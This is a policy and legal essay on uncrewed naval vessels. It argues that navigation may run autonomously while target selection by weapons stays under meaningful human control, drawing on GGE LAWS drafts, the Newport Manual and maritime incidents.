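In late September 2026 the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* left San Diego for the Middle East with a large uncrewed vessel in its group. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) identifies it as the *Seahawk*, which is 42 metres long and can operate for months. The Navy has not disclosed what the ship carries, according to Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* (2026).

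Suppose a similar vessel makes the voyage with missiles in a shipping container on its deck. The Navy has something similar in mind. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026), Rear Admiral Derek Trinque describes standard containers that could hold sensors, supplies or weapons, so the same hull can do different jobs.

An uncrewed naval vessel off California meets a freighter crossing from its right. The uncrewed vessel has to give way, so its software turns it to starboard to pass behind the freighter. The freighter's officer needs the other vessel to behave predictably, whether or not a person chose the turn. A crew would not guarantee a better result, since two fully crewed American destroyers collided with merchant ships in 2017, killing 17 sailors.

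If an uncrewed naval vessel loses its satellite link in the middle of the Pacific, it should keep sailing and steer more independently, because it can still avoid other ships. But its missiles should stay locked, because nobody with authority over them can see what they would hit.

American plans do not clearly separate navigation from weapons. Defense One (2026) reports that a House bill would require the Navy to certify that its drone boats can function while communications are "denied, degraded, intermittent, or limited". This is a sensible safety rule for steering, but if "function" includes selecting targets, the Navy would be certifying that the boats can carry out attacks that nobody could stop. The Navy also plans "Delegated Autonomy Levels", which will define what a crewed or uncrewed unit can do independently. A single level for a whole vessel would be a mistake, because the hypothetical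 vessel needs a high level for navigation and a much lower one for its missiles.

If four small boats in the Gulf head for a carrier group at 30 knots from four nautical miles away, they will arrive in eight minutes. An uncrewed vessel's navigation software only needs to detect them, because it can keep clear of fishing boats and gunboats alike, and a mistake wastes a little fuel. If the targeting system cannot distinguish between them, firing may kill fishermen and holding fire may get sailors killed.

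People get this wrong too. In 2012 a security team on the American supply ship *Rappahannock* fired on a small boat approaching it off Dubai and killed an Indian fisherman. But the law of war requires the people who decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to consider who else is nearby. Eight minutes is long enough for an officer on the carrier to look at the pictures, radio a warning and decide whether to fire on each boat.

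The officer might instead authorise the vessel to fire at any boat of a listed type within a small area for the next ten minutes. This would probably count as control under the text that states adopted in September 2026, at least on Italy's view that control may be indirect. It fits less well with Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks. The dispute between these standards begins only when somebody unlocks the missiles, so neither applied to the turn behind the freighter.

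### When steering is attacking

Sailing and attacking are harder to separate when the boat itself is the explosive. The Newport Manual classifies the remotely controlled, explosive-laden boats that Russia and Ukraine use as weapons rather than warships. *From technology to law* objects that Article 29 doesn't mention explosives or whether a boat is expendable. This is a fair criticism of the manual's reasoning. The Corsair also shows that such a classification is unstable, since the same type of boat can rescue airmen and blow up a month later.

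An explosive boat has to avoid hitting anything for most of its journey, then hit a target at the end. Its software must therefore switch from treating one object as an obstacle to treating it as a destination. The requirement of meaningful human control over weapons concerns who chooses that object.

If an officer chose the dock at Bandar Abbas in advance, the software only had to guide the boat there, as a missile's radar guides it to an aircraft the pilot has picked. If the officer had sent the boats to hit whatever warships they found in the harbour, the software would have chosen the targets, and its steering would have carried out that choice. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS would treat a boat that chose its own targets as a lethal autonomous weapon even if it was used only to destroy objects, because the draft's description does not require anyone to die.

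Even if a commander chooses the target before launch, circumstances can change during the approach. At 35 knots, the Corsair's top speed, the last nautical mile takes about 103 seconds. Suppose that a civilian tug with three people aboard comes alongside the dock during that time. Collision-avoidance software could detect the tug and turn away, but whether it should depends on whether the expected harm to the tug's crew would be excessive and whether a precaution is feasible, such as circling for five minutes until the tug has left. The steering decision therefore involves the kind of judgement that people must make under the law of war. An operator with a working link could make it. Without a link, the commander would have to rely on limits set before launch, such as an instruction to break off if any other vessel comes within 200 metres of the dock.

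The two sets of rules can also conflict after a failed attack. *From technology to law* proposes that uncrewed sea drones should neutralise themselves within an hour after their operators lose control or oversight of them. The proposal is modelled on a 1907 treaty on drifting mines. But a boat without power or lights endangers every ship in the area. A better design would disarm the explosive and keep the lights, engine and collision avoidance working for as long as possible. This requires engineers to build the weapon and navigation functions separately.

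### Civilian vehicles as weapons

An intention to harm people with a driverless vehicle does not mean that human control is missing. In 2016 a man drove a hired lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Suppose an attacker did the same with a hacked driverless lorry, switching off its collision avoidance and sending it down a crowded promenade. The lorry would be a weapon in any ordinary sense, but requiring human control would not help, because a person chose the victims and the lorry did what that person wanted. The crime would be murder, and the useful safeguards would be those against hacking.

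The requirement of meaningful human control can apply even when nobody intends the particular harm. If a commander sends an autonomous weapon after military lorries and it hits a school bus, nobody meant to hit the bus, but preventing such deaths is one of the requirement's main purposes. The commander still intended the weapon to strike something and left software to decide what. A taxi company doesn't intend its cars to strike anything, even if their software is badly flawed.

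Suppose an army fills driverless delivery lorries with explosives and sends them to find and ram enemy vehicles. The lorries are autonomous weapons under the capability test that the chair of the weapons talks applied, even though their manufacturer built them to carry parcels.

Unarmed vehicles are a harder case because the December draft covers only systems that include a weapon, and an army might argue that an empty freighter is not a weapon. But in 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power and brought down a bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. An army could ram an enemy's bridge on purpose. The rules on attacks would apply, since Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, without mentioning weapons. If software chose which bridge to ram, the reasons for human control would be as strong as they are for a missile, even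 if the draft's wording did not cover the freighter.

It is thus better to base the requirement on the function of choosing what to strike than on the type of machine or the intention to harm. This explains why the same boat needs little human control while crossing the Pacific and much more once its missiles are unlocked.

A witness told the UK Parliament that the Ministry of Defence puts any new weapons system through a legal review. Swapping containers between hulls makes this harder, because lawyers have to review the boat together with its payload and targeting software before anyone uses it. Under the December draft, they should also review the system again after any change that significantly affects how it identifies, selects or engages targets.
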